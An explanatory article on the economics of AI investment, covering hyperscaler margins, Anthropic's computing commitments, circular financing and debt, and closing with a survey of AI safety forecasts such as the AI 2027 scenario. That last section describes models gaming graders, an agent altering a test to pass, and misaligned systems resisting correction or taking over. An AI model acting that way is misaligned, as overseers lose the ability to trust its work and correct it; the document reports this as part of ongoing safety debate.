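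Optimists expect growth to last because AI is moving from answering questions to doing work. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, argues that agents, AI programs that carry out tasks in several steps, bring in spending "tied directly to the value these agents deliver". *Microsoft Q1 Earnings* (Millward, 2026) reports that the number of customers who pay for Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant, by usage grew by more than 75% during the quarter. Agents also use storage, databases and ordinary processors, so AI customers buy more of a cloud company's older services.

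### Profit on each extra dollar of sales

The margins in the table imply that extra sales have been very profitable. According to Amazon's (2026) figures, AWS revenue rose by about $13 billion in a year and its operating income by $6.4 billion. Google Cloud added about $15.6 billion of revenue and $7.5 billion of operating income. For both businesses, almost half of each additional dollar of revenue became operating profit.

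Those profits reflect depreciation only on equipment already in use. Much of the hardware the companies bought this year won't add to expenses until later, and today's margins also depend on the depreciation schedules the companies have chosen. The results are good evidence that the equipment now running is profitable, but weaker evidence that the much larger amount on order will be.

The cloud companies also need AI developers, who rent much of their capacity, to earn enough to pay them. The optimists' best example is Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, reports from the prospectus for the company's share sale that its revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.28 billion, 14 times that of a year earlier, while the cost of serving customers rose only 135%, to $2.4 billion. That cost therefore fell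 from nearly 90 cents of each dollar of revenue to about 15 cents.

Anthropic also says that it makes more than two dollars of revenue for every dollar it spends on computing infrastructure. This ratio leaves out salaries and other non-computing costs. In the first half of the year, revenue was 6.8 times the cost of serving customers, but only 1.35 times the computing cost when the $9.7 billion spent on computing to develop future models is included. The ratio Anthropic gives may fall between these figures because it excludes part of the research computing, or because it describes more recent months, when revenue was probably higher.

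The lower ratio is the safer guide for an investor, because a developer could stop training new models and report far higher profits for a while, but would soon lose customers to rivals with better ones. Even by this measure, Anthropic had about $4.2 billion left from six months of revenue for costs other than computing, though it has also committed to much larger computing bills in future.

### Returns inside advertising and search

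Some of the return on AI never appears in cloud revenue, because companies use the equipment to improve their own products. Advertising accounts for $63.1 billion of Meta's $64.6 billion in quarterly revenue, so Meta's AI spending has to pay off mostly there. Advertising revenue rose 26% in the third quarter, as Meta showed 10% more ads and charged 14% more for each (EconoTimes, *Meta Posts 26% Ad Growth*, 2026). Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said that "our investments are paying off" (Gerut, *Meta’s revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion*, 2026). Better targeting would explain the higher prices, but so would a strong economy, and Meta's results do not separate the two.

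The evidence from Google is mixed. Pichai credits AI with the fastest growth in search queries for five years (Xinhua, *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income*, 2026). But growth in search revenue slowed from 19% in the first quarter to 17% in the second and 12% in the third, when analysts had expected 15%. The portfolio manager David Wagner described investors' fear of "AI cannibalizing the franchise" (Gerut, *Alphabet’s Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion*, 2026). Clicks on Google's ads grew 8%, more slowly than earlier in the year (Rijo, *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3*, 2026). People may be asking Google more questions but clicking on fewer ads per question because AI summaries already answer them.

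Other figures for internal returns are also hard to interpret. Amazon says that customers who use Rufus, its AI shopping assistant, are 60% more likely to complete a purchase, but people who consult a shopping assistant may already be more inclined to buy. S&P Global's *Hyperscaler earnings quarterly* (2026), which cites the Rufus figure, acknowledged in March that the companies were benefiting internally, but noted that market analysts could not yet link AI investment to appreciable returns. Cloud results have improved much since then, while the evidence from search has weakened.

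### Paying from operating cash

JPMorgan made the main cash-flow argument in June 2026. *What bubble?* (Estrada, 2026) reports that the bank expected hyperscalers' capex to reach $650 billion in 2026 and exceed $1.1 trillion in 2027, while their operating cash flow (the cash their businesses generate before capex) would pass $900 billion by 2027. On these figures, the companies could pay for about four-fifths of their 2027 capex from operating cash flow and would need around $200 billion from lenders, shareholders or savings. Analysts cited in the article regard the companies' heavier borrowing as a choice to borrow while conditions are good, and say they can reduce their debts later.

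The argument applies to a few very rich companies. JPMorgan forecast $5.5 trillion of AI capital spending worldwide through 2030, with $4.1 trillion of it, about three-quarters, financed by debt. Many of the other builders have no advertising or software business to pay the interest if AI revenue comes late.

Spending has also risen faster than JPMorgan expected. Four companies alone now plan to spend at least $720 billion in 2026. Amazon's operating cash flow grew 29% to $168.3 billion over the twelve months to September but covered only about 80% of its capex. Alphabet's operating cash flow covered about 83% of its capex in the third quarter, when the company also sold $12.4 billion of stock and $28.7 billion of notes (Rijo, 2026, *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit*). Both companies therefore already have roughly the shortfall that JPMorgan's figures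 implied for 2027. Meta's cash flow almost covered its capex, and Microsoft said in July that it expected its free cash flow to stay positive in fiscal 2027 (Herrera, 2026, *Microsoft’s cloud growth accelerates, and so too does the spending*).

Synergy Research Group's *Justifying the Explosive Growth in Hyperscale CAPEX* (2025) argued that 20 large cloud and internet companies could comfortably afford capex of 16% of revenue, because telephone companies typically spend 16–18%. That comparison no longer holds for Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta, whose capex was about 43% of revenue in the third quarter of 2026.

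Luke Lango, an independent technology analyst whom Gerut quotes, calls Alphabet's difficulty "a 'how do we pay for it' problem" rather than a lack of demand. That is a fair reading of the cloud results. But operating cash comes largely from older businesses such as advertising, retail and software, so it lets a company survive a bad investment without improving the return on that investment.

### Why too little capacity might cost more

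Jassy told investors that AI is a once-in-a-lifetime opportunity and that Amazon must invest to keep its lead, 鲍 reports. In his account, moving data and programs to AWS leads customers to buy AI services there, and those services increase their use of storage and ordinary computing. If he is right, a customer who can't get AI capacity from AWS may take its storage and ordinary computing elsewhere too.

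A company has to decide how much to build before it knows what customers will want. Suppose it is considering one more chip. If it buys the chip and demand falls short, it loses S. If it does not buy and a customer appears, it misses out on M. When p is the chance that a customer will be ready on time, buying is worthwhile if

p × M > (1 − p) × S, or p > S / (S + M)

The hypothetical chip costs 100 and has a present value of 113.7, so a missed sale means 13.7 in lost profit. The last column assumes that the customer also never returns, which loses another 50 in future profit.

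| If no customer is ready on time, the chip | Loss on the chip | Chance of demand needed to buy | Chance needed if customers leave for good |
|---|---|---|---|
| sits idle for one year | 13.5 | 50% | 17% |
| sits idle for two years | 38.3 | 74% | 38% |
| never earns anything | 100 | 88% | 61% |

The case for building early depends on how long demand would fall short of a company's capacity and how much future business it would lose by turning customers away. If those customers would never return and idle chips would soon be used, the company should buy many chips that it probably won't need at first. It should buy only the chips it is almost certain to use if customers would come back later and surplus chips might never earn anything.

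Short-lived equipment weakens the case, because chips lose value even while unused. Microsoft's Amy Hood said about three-quarters of the company's capital spending in the quarter went to short-lived assets, according to 格隆汇. Land, buildings and grid connections keep more of their value, so a company can sensibly secure sites early and order some chips later.

The case is also weaker when rivals all build at once. If they overestimate the same customers' demand, their surpluses will arrive together and the rents they can charge for spare chips will fall. The 50 of future profit is largely a transfer, since one cloud company gains roughly what another loses. Each company may therefore be right to build more while the industry as a whole builds too much.

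In a general shortage, customers who can't get capacity from Amazon will not easily find it at Microsoft or Google, so for now missed sales may only be delayed. A company is most at risk of losing customers for good if it holds back on spending while its rivals catch up with demand.

### What optimists assume about timelines and harm

Jassy expects AWS revenue to grow by more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028 and to pass $1 trillion a year within five to ten years. From the current annual rate of $184 billion, two years of 40% growth would bring it to about $360 billion. Revenue would then have to grow about 40% a year to reach $1 trillion by the fifth year, or about 14% a year to reach it by the tenth. These forecasts require AI to keep improving and businesses to keep finding paid work for it, without a pause of several years, but they do not require AI to match human abilities by any particular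 date.

A long interruption is especially costly when chips are short-lived. The hypothetical chip, which earns 30 a year, breaks even at a hazard rate of about 4.5%. If it earned 40 a year, it would break even at about 14%. Investors who expect very strong demand can therefore accept a higher risk of a halt than those who expect thin margins.

Optimists also have to assume that companies can insure against most of the harm AI does, or that regulators can limit it without stopping the business. Meta bore a comparable cost, unrelated to AI, in its third quarter. A $10 billion charge for a settlement with state attorneys general over young users' safety reduced its operating income from $22.9 billion to $13 billion, yet it remained profitable and raised the lower end of its capex guidance. AI companies could likewise treat many lawsuits, fines and safety rules as expenses, but not a disaster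 that cost more than they own or led governments to shut down data centers.

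## The case that revenue will fall short

Investors who doubt the AI boom usually begin by calculating how much customers would have to pay each year for companies to earn a return that justifies their investment in chips and data centers. They then compare that amount with what customers pay now. Fast-growing cloud sales do not refute their argument, because sales can still fall behind if investment grows faster.

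### How much revenue the investment needs

Suppose equipment costs K and lasts n years, its owner wants a yearly return of r, and a share m of revenue remains after running costs. The owner then needs yearly revenue of

(K / m) × r / (1 − (1 + r)^−n)

The chips in the earlier example cost 100 and last five years. At a 10% return they must earn 26.4 a year after running costs, so the 30 they earned was enough. If running costs take half of revenue, customers must pay 52.8 a year. Equipment that never wore out would have to earn only 10 a year after running costs.

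David Cahn, a partner at the venture capital firm Sequoia, published the best-known version of this calculation in *AI's $600B Question* in June 2024. He started with Nvidia's data center sales, which he expected to reach a rate of $150 billion a year by the end of 2024. He doubled that figure because chips make up about half the cost of owning and running a data center, then doubled it again to give businesses selling AI services a 50% gross margin, which brought the total to $600 billion. In a 2023 version of the argument, he described the result as the revenue that one year's chips must generate over their lifetime. Many readers have since treated it as the revenue needed every year, which is correct only if chip purchases stay level.

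The consulting firm Bain used a different shortcut in its *Technology Report 2025*. It reckoned that cloud companies can sustain capex of about a quarter of their revenue. Bain estimated that meeting the demand for AI computing by 2030 would take about $500 billion of capex a year, which would require $2 trillion in annual revenue. It thought businesses could find about $1.2 trillion of this by moving their existing computing budgets to the cloud and reinvesting what AI saved them, leaving a shortfall of $800 billion.

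JPMorgan estimated in a November 2025 research note that AI investment would need to generate $650 billion a year in revenue to earn a 10% return. J.P. Morgan Asset Management repeated the figure in January 2026 but applied it to "current AI investments", whereas the original estimate covered the roughly $5 trillion that the bank expected companies to invest through 2030.

| | Cahn | Bain | JPMorgan |
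|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | $300 billion, the cost of one year's data centers | $500 billion a year by 2030 | About $5 trillion through 2030 |
| Target return | Costs plus a seller's margin, with no profit for cloud companies | Not stated | 10% a year |
| Margin | 50% gross margin | Not stated | Not stated, but about 77% after running costs fits the figures |
| Asset life | Not stated | Not stated | Unlimited |
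| Revenue needed | $600 billion over the chips' life | $2 trillion a year | $650 billion a year |
| New revenue? | Yes, from AI services | Partly | Apparently, since the bank equates it to $35 a month from every iPhone user |

JPMorgan's requirement is low for so much capital because the bank assumed that the revenue would continue forever. A 10% return on $5 trillion is $500 billion a year, which leaves $150 billion of the required $650 billion for running costs and nothing for new chips. If chips last five years, buildings 20 and power equipment 25, and spending is divided among them as in Lee and Greenbaum's 2026 forecast, the same return would require earnings of about $1.06 trillion a year after running costs. If half of revenue remained after those costs, customers would have to pay about $2.1 trillion a year. The requirement would be smaller until around the end of 2030, when all of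 this equipment would first be in service together.

The older estimates are also based on a smaller boom. Hyperscalers' spending in 2026 passed the level Bain projected for 2030. Applying Cahn's method to the $370 billion of Nvidia revenue that Lee and Greenbaum forecast for 2026 gives a required revenue of about $1.5 trillion.

### A comparison with current revenue

Adding up AI companies' revenue can count the same money twice. Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, calculates that Anthropic spent about 58 cents of each dollar of third-quarter revenue on computing and infrastructure. Much of that money went to cloud companies, which counted it as their own revenue. Adding their revenue to Anthropic's would therefore count one dollar from a customer as much as $1.58.

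Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that Anthropic's quarterly revenue rose from $1.4 billion to $17.0 billion in a year. The combined quarterly revenue of AWS, Azure and Google Cloud rose by about $39 billion over the same period. Adding the two increases and subtracting Anthropic's whole computing bill of $9.9 billion to avoid double counting leaves about $45 billion of additional revenue a quarter, or roughly $180 billion a year.

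This figure is rough. It includes cloud growth that comes from ordinary computing and from AI developers who pay with investors' money. But it leaves out advertising gains, Microsoft's sales of AI software and whatever OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, earns beyond its payments to the three clouds.

The next table shows how much yearly revenue each year's capex would have to add to earn a 10% return, assuming the same asset lives as before. The capex figures come from Vanguard's series, and the 2027 figure is the low end of the consensus.

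| Year of investment | Capex ($ billion) | Revenue needed if 75% remains after running costs ($ billion) | Revenue needed if 50% remains ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 416 | 117 | 176 |
| 2026 | 777 | 219 | 329 |
| 2027 | 1,100 | 310 | 466 |

A 50% margin is more realistic for AI that customers buy from a developer. Excluding computing and a charge for matching employees' donations, Anthropic's costs were about a third of its third-quarter revenue, and cloud companies still had to pay for electricity and staff out of the 58 cents.

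The past year's revenue growth was therefore about what the investment of 2025 required. The investment of 2026 requires nearly twice as much growth, and that of 2027 requires still more. The table somewhat overstates the need, because hyperscalers also buy equipment for ordinary computing and to replace old machines. The doubters have to show that AI revenue will stop accelerating while the bills for equipment already on order continue to grow, not that it is small today.

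The required revenue depends more on how long chips last than on the return investors want. Raising the target return from 10% to 15% increases the required revenue by about 18%, while cutting the life of chips from five years to three increases it by about 42%.

Even if all of the three clouds' revenue came from AI, that revenue plus Anthropic's sales would total about $470 billion a year after the same subtraction. This is below JPMorgan's $650 billion and far below $2 trillion, though at the current pace of growth the total could reach $650 billion within a few years.

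### Anthropic's commitments and contracted revenue

In the October prospectus for its share sale, Anthropic disclosed at least $475 billion of future cloud purchases, and up to about $750 billion including chip leases. By comparison, it had $10.8 billion of remaining performance obligations as of June. This measure combines deferred revenue with non-cancelable orders that the company has yet to record as revenue, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Lists Remaining Performance Obligations and Commitments* (2026). About 80% of first-half revenue came from businesses that pay according to use. Kahn reports that many of Anthropic's customers can cut their usage or leave with little or no notice.

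An amended filing a week later raised both figures. Commitments rose to $895.4 billion, which *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) describes as spending over the next two decades. Contracted revenue rose to $13.8 billion as of September 30, with about 75% due within twelve months, according to *Anthropic未履行合同金额138亿美元，预计未来12个月确认75%* (钛媒体, 2026). The commitments are about 65 times the contracted revenue.

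That ratio exaggerates the danger because it compares two decades of bills with orders that mostly cover one year. A fairer comparison covers the next twelve months, when Anthropic owes $69.8 billion and can count on about $10 billion from contracts. If revenue stayed at the third-quarter rate, it would total $67.8 billion, slightly less than the bills, and the company would still have to pay its staff. Anthropic therefore needs to keep increasing its revenue or draw on its cash.

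Some of the $895.4 billion is firmer than the rest. Sean lists the minimum payments that Anthropic owes even for capacity it leaves unused. Microsoft is due $44.9 billion, Amazon $110 billion and Google $121.3 billion. If Anthropic spends less than the minimum with Google or Amazon, it must pay the difference. It can, however, cancel any block of capacity that Microsoft fails to deliver. AdValorem's *Anthropic’s Amended S-1* (2026) puts the part that Anthropic could terminate, or that depends on conditions, at about $213.8 billion. But EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) reports another $150–175 billion of estimated computing payments outside the total.

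According to AdValorem, nearly half of the commitments fall before the end of 2030, or a little over $100 billion a year. If computing continued to take 58% of revenue, Anthropic would need to average about $175 billion a year in revenue, more than two and a half times the current rate. PitchBook (2026) calculated that the company's $965 billion valuation in May required even higher revenue, $345–450 billion in 2030, at gross margins of 40–50%. With a margin below 35%, the shares would be worth 70–81% less.

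The third-quarter results gave doubters some support. Quarterly revenue growth slowed from 144% to 47%. Price cuts and discounts reduced revenue by about $600 million, and Anthropic went from an operating profit of $974 million to a loss of $567 million. It attributed the loss mainly to $5.0 billion of computing it rented at short notice, at much higher prices than under its long contracts, and to $2.0 billion of charges for the donation program. These higher prices also explain why a growing developer would sign long contracts.

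Optimists reply that charging by usage is normal, since cloud companies sell much of their computing that way. Anthropic's customers also tend to stay and buy more. Its net revenue retention is about 900%, meaning that existing customers now spend about nine times what the same customers spent a year earlier. More than 1,900 customers each brought in over $1 million in the past year, so losing any one of them would matter little. The ninefold increase came in an exceptional year, however, and customers who raised their spending that much without a contract can also cut it quickly. Having many customers offers little protection if a cheaper rival attracts many of them at once.

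Anthropic could probably survive a year or two of disappointing sales on its cash and available credit, but it could not meet its later commitments without the growth it expects. It had $146.6 billion of cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September. In November, it received about $91.6 billion from its public share sale and another $26.0 billion from a private sale to suppliers, both before fees (Anthropic, 2026). Together these sums would cover nearly four years of payments at the next twelve months' rate, and perhaps three-fifths of everything due by the end of 2030.

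### Suppliers that invest in their customers

All seven buyers in the private sale supply the AI industry: AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and an arm of the chipmaker TSMC. Analysts call such arrangements circular financing because a supplier gives money to a customer, which then spends it on the supplier's products.

Suppose a chipmaker invests $10 in an AI developer, which spends the money on the chipmaker's chips. The chipmaker reports $10 of new sales. If its gross margin is 75%, the chips cost $2.50 to make, so it has acquired $10 of shares for a net $2.50. This is a good bargain if the developer finds paying customers. If it doesn't, the chipmaker loses both the value of its shares and the developer's future orders, and anyone who took the original sale as evidence of demand was misled.

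Vamvakidis and Wu of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) report in *Global Financial Markets Face Rising Risks From AI, Bond Yields, and Cyberattacks* (2026) that companies have received about $300 billion of equity and $650 billion of debt through 14 such deals since 2023, in exchange for $1.4 trillion of future revenue commitments. That is 68 cents of finance for each dollar of promised sales. Trouble at a few of these companies would lower revenue forecasts across the group and weaken the debt behind the deals.

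Circular financing is a smaller concern for Anthropic than the mismatch between its bills and its contracts. Google is both a supplier to Anthropic and a major investor in it. It owned about 14% of the company in June and had agreed in April to invest up to $40 billion more, according to Fortune (2026). But Anthropic's third-quarter sales exceeded its computing bill by about $7 billion, so it could have paid the bill without money from suppliers. Circular financing is a greater concern for developers whose computing costs exceed their sales.

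The cloud companies' large backlogs also depend on a few such customers. Anthropic's minimum commitment equals about 19% of the AWS backlog and a little under a quarter of Google Cloud's. Microsoft told investors in January 2026 that OpenAI accounted for about 45% of its commercial backlog. The contracts bind the developers, but Anthropic has only $13.8 billion of firm orders, compared with the $276.2 billion it has promised the three cloud companies.

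### The move from cash to debt

Hyperscalers paid for the early part of the boom mostly from operating cash. *Financing the AI boom* (2026), a January bulletin from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, describes a shift toward debt. It describes a rapidly growing role for private credit, meaning loans from investment funds instead of banks or public bond markets. According to Dow Jones' *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026), the Bank of England expects hyperscalers to issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026. That would be over twice the previous year's amount and around 8% of all bonds from investment-grade companies.

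Debt can turn disappointing revenue into a default, though it does not make the project itself less profitable. If a firm buys the example's chips with its own money and they earn 18 a year instead of 30, it has made a poor investment. If it borrowed 80 of the 100 at 7% over five years, it owes 19.5 a year and cannot cover that from the chips' income. Its lenders then lose money too, and may refuse the next borrower, even one with good customers. A builder who needs several rounds of loans to finish a data center can therefore fail before the building has earned anything.

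The BIS, the IMF and the Bank of England all described this danger in 2026. BIS's *Annual Economic Report 2026* (2026) lists the sustainability of AI investment as one of four pressure points in the world economy. BIS economists modeled the race between AI companies as a contest in which each spends more to win a market that only a few can dominate. In their model, the combined gain after investment costs shrinks as competition intensifies, and can become negative. According to the report, disappointing returns "could trigger a sudden pullback in financing" (quoted in Fortune, 2026).

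The IMF grew more cautious during the year. In April, the IMF (2026) noted that AI companies increasingly relied on circular financing, but judged the effect on financial stability modest for now. By October, it ranked a fall in AI-related asset prices among three prominent risks and recommended limits on leverage (investing with borrowed money) in AI and private credit. *IMF呼吁采取行动防范三大金融稳定风险* (耿 and 刘, 2026) reports the IMF's view that these risks would not necessarily threaten the financial system by themselves, but that existing weaknesses could amplify them until they did.

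In November, the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and warned that stress in one area had become more likely to spread to others. It also found that repeated swings in investors' expectations had caused only limited spillovers between markets so far, and that the British financial system had been resilient.

None of the three institutions predicted a halt or gave a probability for one. Their warnings are evidence that a revenue shortfall would do more damage now than in 2024, when the companies could have absorbed most of the loss themselves. They provide little evidence about whether a shortfall will happen.

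### Doubts about returns and doubts about the technology

Someone can expect AI investors to lose heavily and still think AI is very useful. Railways in the 1840s and fiber-optic cables in the 1990s ruined many of the people who paid for them, but passengers and internet users benefited for decades. Bankruptcy can even help users, because a new owner who pays 40 for equipment that originally cost 100 needs only two-fifths as much income to earn the same rate of return and can charge lower prices.

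An AI crash would leave less behind than the crashes in railway and cable investment did. Track and cable last for decades, but chips, which make up about 65% of the 2026 spending in Lee and Greenbaum's forecast, could be nearly worthless a few years after a crash. The buildings, grid connections and trained models might remain useful for longer, although models also become outdated quickly when rivals release better ones.

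Revenue could also fall short because AI works well. In one of four possible outcomes in a BIS model, companies automate so much work that income moves from workers to the owners of AI. Workers then have less to spend, so the market for what AI produces shrinks and further investment becomes unprofitable. The BIS notes that AI has not yet displaced workers on a large scale.

Competition could disappoint investors sooner, even if AI is useful. Anthropic gave up $600 million in one quarter through lower prices and discounts, and its customers kept that money. If rivals keep cutting prices and customers do not buy enough extra AI to compensate, developers will struggle to pay for their computing while the businesses that use AI save money.

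## The case that AI will be powerful soon and dangerous

Many AI safety researchers expect the money now going into chips to produce systems that do most intellectual work better than people, perhaps within a few years, and they think nobody yet knows how to keep such systems under control. They therefore see a forecast that nine companies will spend $1.5 trillion next year as a reason to expect danger sooner. Investors disagree about whether customers will pay for more capable AI, but most of them treat the capability itself as good news.

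### From spending to loss of control

People who expect AI to become powerful soon and dangerous argue that spending buys computing power, which combines with better algorithms to produce more capable models. They expect those models to take over much of the work of AI research, so that their successors arrive sooner. They warn that models may eventually work too fast and too well for people to direct them.

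Researchers often combine hardware and algorithms into one quantity, effective compute, which counts a better algorithm as if it were extra hardware. If a new method trains an equally good model with a third of the chips, effective compute has tripled. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the hedge fund Situational Awareness, estimates that effective compute has grown about tenfold a year, with hardware and algorithms each contributing a factor of about three, according to 凤凰网's *“AI股神”167页投资信引爆硅谷，马斯克亲自下场点评* (2026). Investment forecasts cover only the hardware part of this growth.

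Automated research would make algorithms improve faster. If AI doubled their pace of improvement, they would contribute a factor of nine in a year instead of three. Effective compute would then grow 27-fold instead of ninefold, which is 1.5 years' worth of growth at the old pace. 晓静 (2026) reports in *爆仓的“AI股神”写了一封167页的长信* that Aschenbrenner believes algorithms already improve two to three times as fast as before. He also expects 2027 alone to bring about three years' worth of progress. Unless hardware also improves faster, that would require algorithms to improve at about five times the old pace.

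His best evidence comes from METR, an independent evaluation group. METR used Anthropic's internal data to estimate that by October 2026 the company's models were improving 1.9 times as fast as before on well-defined tasks. It attributed about 80% of the speedup to AI-assisted research.

Less measurement supports the last step, from automated research to loss of control. Developers train models partly by rewarding answers that graders score highly. A model can learn to earn the score without doing what people wanted, as when a programming agent alters a test instead of fixing the program. People catch many such cases while they can still check the work. If AI did a year of research in a week, people would have to rely on other AI systems to check it, and those might have the same faults. A capable system with unintended goals would also have a reason to resist correction, which would stop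 it from achieving those goals.

### The AI 2027 scenario

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), written for the nonprofit forecasting group AI Futures Project, turned this argument into a story with dates and quantities. In the story, an imaginary company called OpenBrain automates most of its research by mid-2027, which makes its progress ten times faster. It then creates a superhuman AI researcher whose goals differ from those its makers intended. In one of the story's two endings, the company slows down and regains control. In the other, it keeps racing against China, and AI eventually kills almost everyone.

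*Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to the scenario, set out its assumptions about money and hardware. Dean measured computing power in H100 equivalents, each equal to one Nvidia H100 accelerator. He expected the world's total computing power to grow about 2.25-fold a year, because each year chips would become 1.35 times as efficient and makers would produce 1.65 times as many.

| | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
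|---|---|---|---|
| World spending on AI data centers | $400 billion | $600 billion | $1 trillion |
| World stock of H100 equivalents | 18 million | 40 million | 100 million |
| Leading company's revenue | $14 billion | $45 billion | $140 billion |
| Leading company's computing cost | $16 billion | $40 billion | $100 billion |

The leading company's computing power would grow about 40-fold by the end of 2027, faster than the world's, because the company would also use a larger share of the total. Dean then estimated how the company would divide that computing power and how much AI would speed up its research.

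| Quarter of 2027 | Research speed compared with no AI help | Computing power for experiments | Computing power for serving customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4 times | 14% | 20% |
| Second | 10 times | 21% | 19% |
| Third | 50 times | 28% | 18% |
| Fourth | 2,000 times | 35% | 13% |

Running the AI researchers takes only 6% of the company's computing power. Experiments take far more, because the company's hundreds of thousands of AI researchers produce more ideas than its chips can test. Alignment, the research on making AI pursue the goals people intend, gets 3% of internal work, down from 5% in 2024. Because the company has grown, that is still about 90 times the 2024 amount, but the computing power for making models more capable grows about 150-fold.

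Dean calls the division of computing power "a best guess not an informed forecast". The figures for revenue and research speed are also based on the assumption that progress will be as rapid as the scenario describes, so they are not independent evidence for it.

Actual spending and revenue have exceeded these figures. Goldman's economists put AI investment in 2026 at $1.1 trillion. Anthropic's revenue was running at $81 billion a year in October, while Dean had expected the leading company to reach $50 billion by the end of the year. But dollars are an imperfect measure of computing power. Dean expected the cost of one H100 equivalent to fall from $20,000 in 2026 to $15,000 in 2027, which would raise the number a trillion dollars buys from 50 million to 67 million. A spending forecast that rises only because memory chips cost more is no reason to expect danger sooner.

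Strong revenue does not reassure people who accept this argument. OpenBrain earns more than ever in the year it automates its research. Customers pay for work they can use today, which is not evidence of how a much more capable system would behave if nobody could stop it. Weak revenue might not be reassuring either, because competition between developers could hold revenue down while capability kept rising, as a reader pointed out on the AI Futures Project's blog.

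### How the authors have moved their dates

Many readers took the title of AI 2027 to mean that its authors expected superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, in 2027. Kokotajlo and colleagues explain in a footnote that the scenario shows something like their mode, or single likeliest outcome, and that their median dates were somewhat later. A median date has half the probability on each side, so it falls later than the mode when a forecaster also allows for many distant dates.

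Kokotajlo and his co-authors first moved their AI 2027 dates back, then partly forward again. eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time* quotes Kokotajlo as writing that things "seem to be going somewhat slower than the AI 2027 scenario". The article says the revised outlook puts autonomous AI research in the early 2030s and superintelligence around 2034.

The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) concerns an earlier milestone, the automated coder. A company has one when it would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. In three months, Kokotajlo's median for this milestone moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and his co-author Eli Lifland's moved by a similar amount. Later in 2026, the group moved its dates slightly earlier again. It also clarified that its dates assume development goes as fast as technically feasible,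 so an investor who uses them has to allow separately for a government slowdown.

Kokotajlo has also made a simple extrapolation from how much AI speeds up programmers. He estimates that AI makes programmers at the leading companies about twice as fast, that the gain over normal speed doubles every five months, and that a twentyfold speedup would correspond to an automated coder. The gain has to grow from 1 to 19 times normal speed, which takes a little over four doublings, or about 21 months. If the speedup today were only 1.2 times, the automated coder would arrive about a year later. If the gain doubled every ten months, it would arrive 21 months later. The date therefore depends heavily on how fast the gain grows, and a few years of data cannot show whether that rate will hold.

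### Personal estimates of the danger

Estimates of how likely a disaster is rest on much less evidence than estimates of when powerful AI will arrive. Forbes Australia reported in *‘Sock puppets’* (2026) that Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, told an audience in Toronto in November 2026 that he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover" within three years. He worries that training rewards models for high scores instead of for helping people, and that models are learning to game the grading.

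Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the risk of human extinction within a decade above 10% in September 2026. He judged current models low-risk, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (2026).

Both statements are personal judgments, and they concern different events over different periods. AI could take control without killing everyone, so someone could think a takeover is much more likely than extinction without contradicting themselves.

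### A halt, more safety research, or a bet on AI

People who take the danger seriously disagree about what should happen to AI spending. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares call for governments to stop the development of superintelligence worldwide, because they expect any such system built with present methods to be lethal. On their view, much of the forecast investment should not happen.

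Others would let development continue but spend more of the money on safety. In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024) asked companies and public funders to devote at least a third of their AI research budgets to safety and ethical use. If OpenBrain gave a third of its internal computing power to alignment in late 2027, alignment would get about eleven times as much as Dean projected and work on capabilities would get about 31% less, though total capex could stay the same.

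Leopold Aschenbrenner, who once worked at OpenAI on controlling superhuman AI, invests on the assumption that powerful AI will arrive soon. His fund, named after an essay he published in 2024, bought shares in data center suppliers and bet against software companies that AI might replace, according to a New Yorker account quoted in *On Leopold Aschenbrenner* (Varun, 2026).

In a letter to investors dated November 24, 2026, Aschenbrenner predicted "full-on superintelligence" in 2028 (Dina, 2026, *Aschenbrenner investor letter sees ‘full-on superintelligence in 2028’*). He expects Claude to automate half of Anthropic's research and development by June 2027 and 95% by November. He concedes that the curve behind these dates is a hypothesis, not a fit to data (凤凰网).

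He also expects OpenAI and Anthropic to reach more than $1 trillion in combined annual revenue by the end of 2027, well above the $650 billion that JPMorgan calculated for the whole industry. He suggests they could reach $1 trillion if 50,000 people each used $20 million of Claude a year. His own fund spends at about that rate, but that is weak evidence that 50,000 other users would find the work worth the price.

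The fund's record shows how risky it can be to act on such a forecast. Its investments gained 439% in the first half of 2026, then lost 65% in the third quarter. An investor who put in 100 in January had about 189 at the end of September, while one who put in 100 at the end of June had 35.

Most of the loss came in July, when the fund fell 67%. For each dollar of its own capital, it held about $1.60 of shares and had bet against another $1.00 of shares, 晓静 reports. With those positions, the fund would lose 68% of its capital if the shares it held fell 30% and the shares it had bet against rose 20%. The fund sold most of its public portfolio to the investment firm Citadel and has since stopped borrowing.

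The latest disclosed positions of Leopold Aschenbrenner's AI fund date from September 30. Its reported holdings had fallen 92% in three months, to $1.58 billion, according to *Leopold Aschenbrenner's AI Fund Cut Its Reported Holdings 92% in One Quarter* (Beren, 2026). They included more than $440 million of shares in SharonAI, an Australian AI cloud company, and much smaller stakes in Cleanspark, IREN, Bitdeer and Fermi. The fund also held call options, which gain value when a share price rises, on the cloud provider Nebius, the memory maker Sandisk and the power supplier Bloom Energy.

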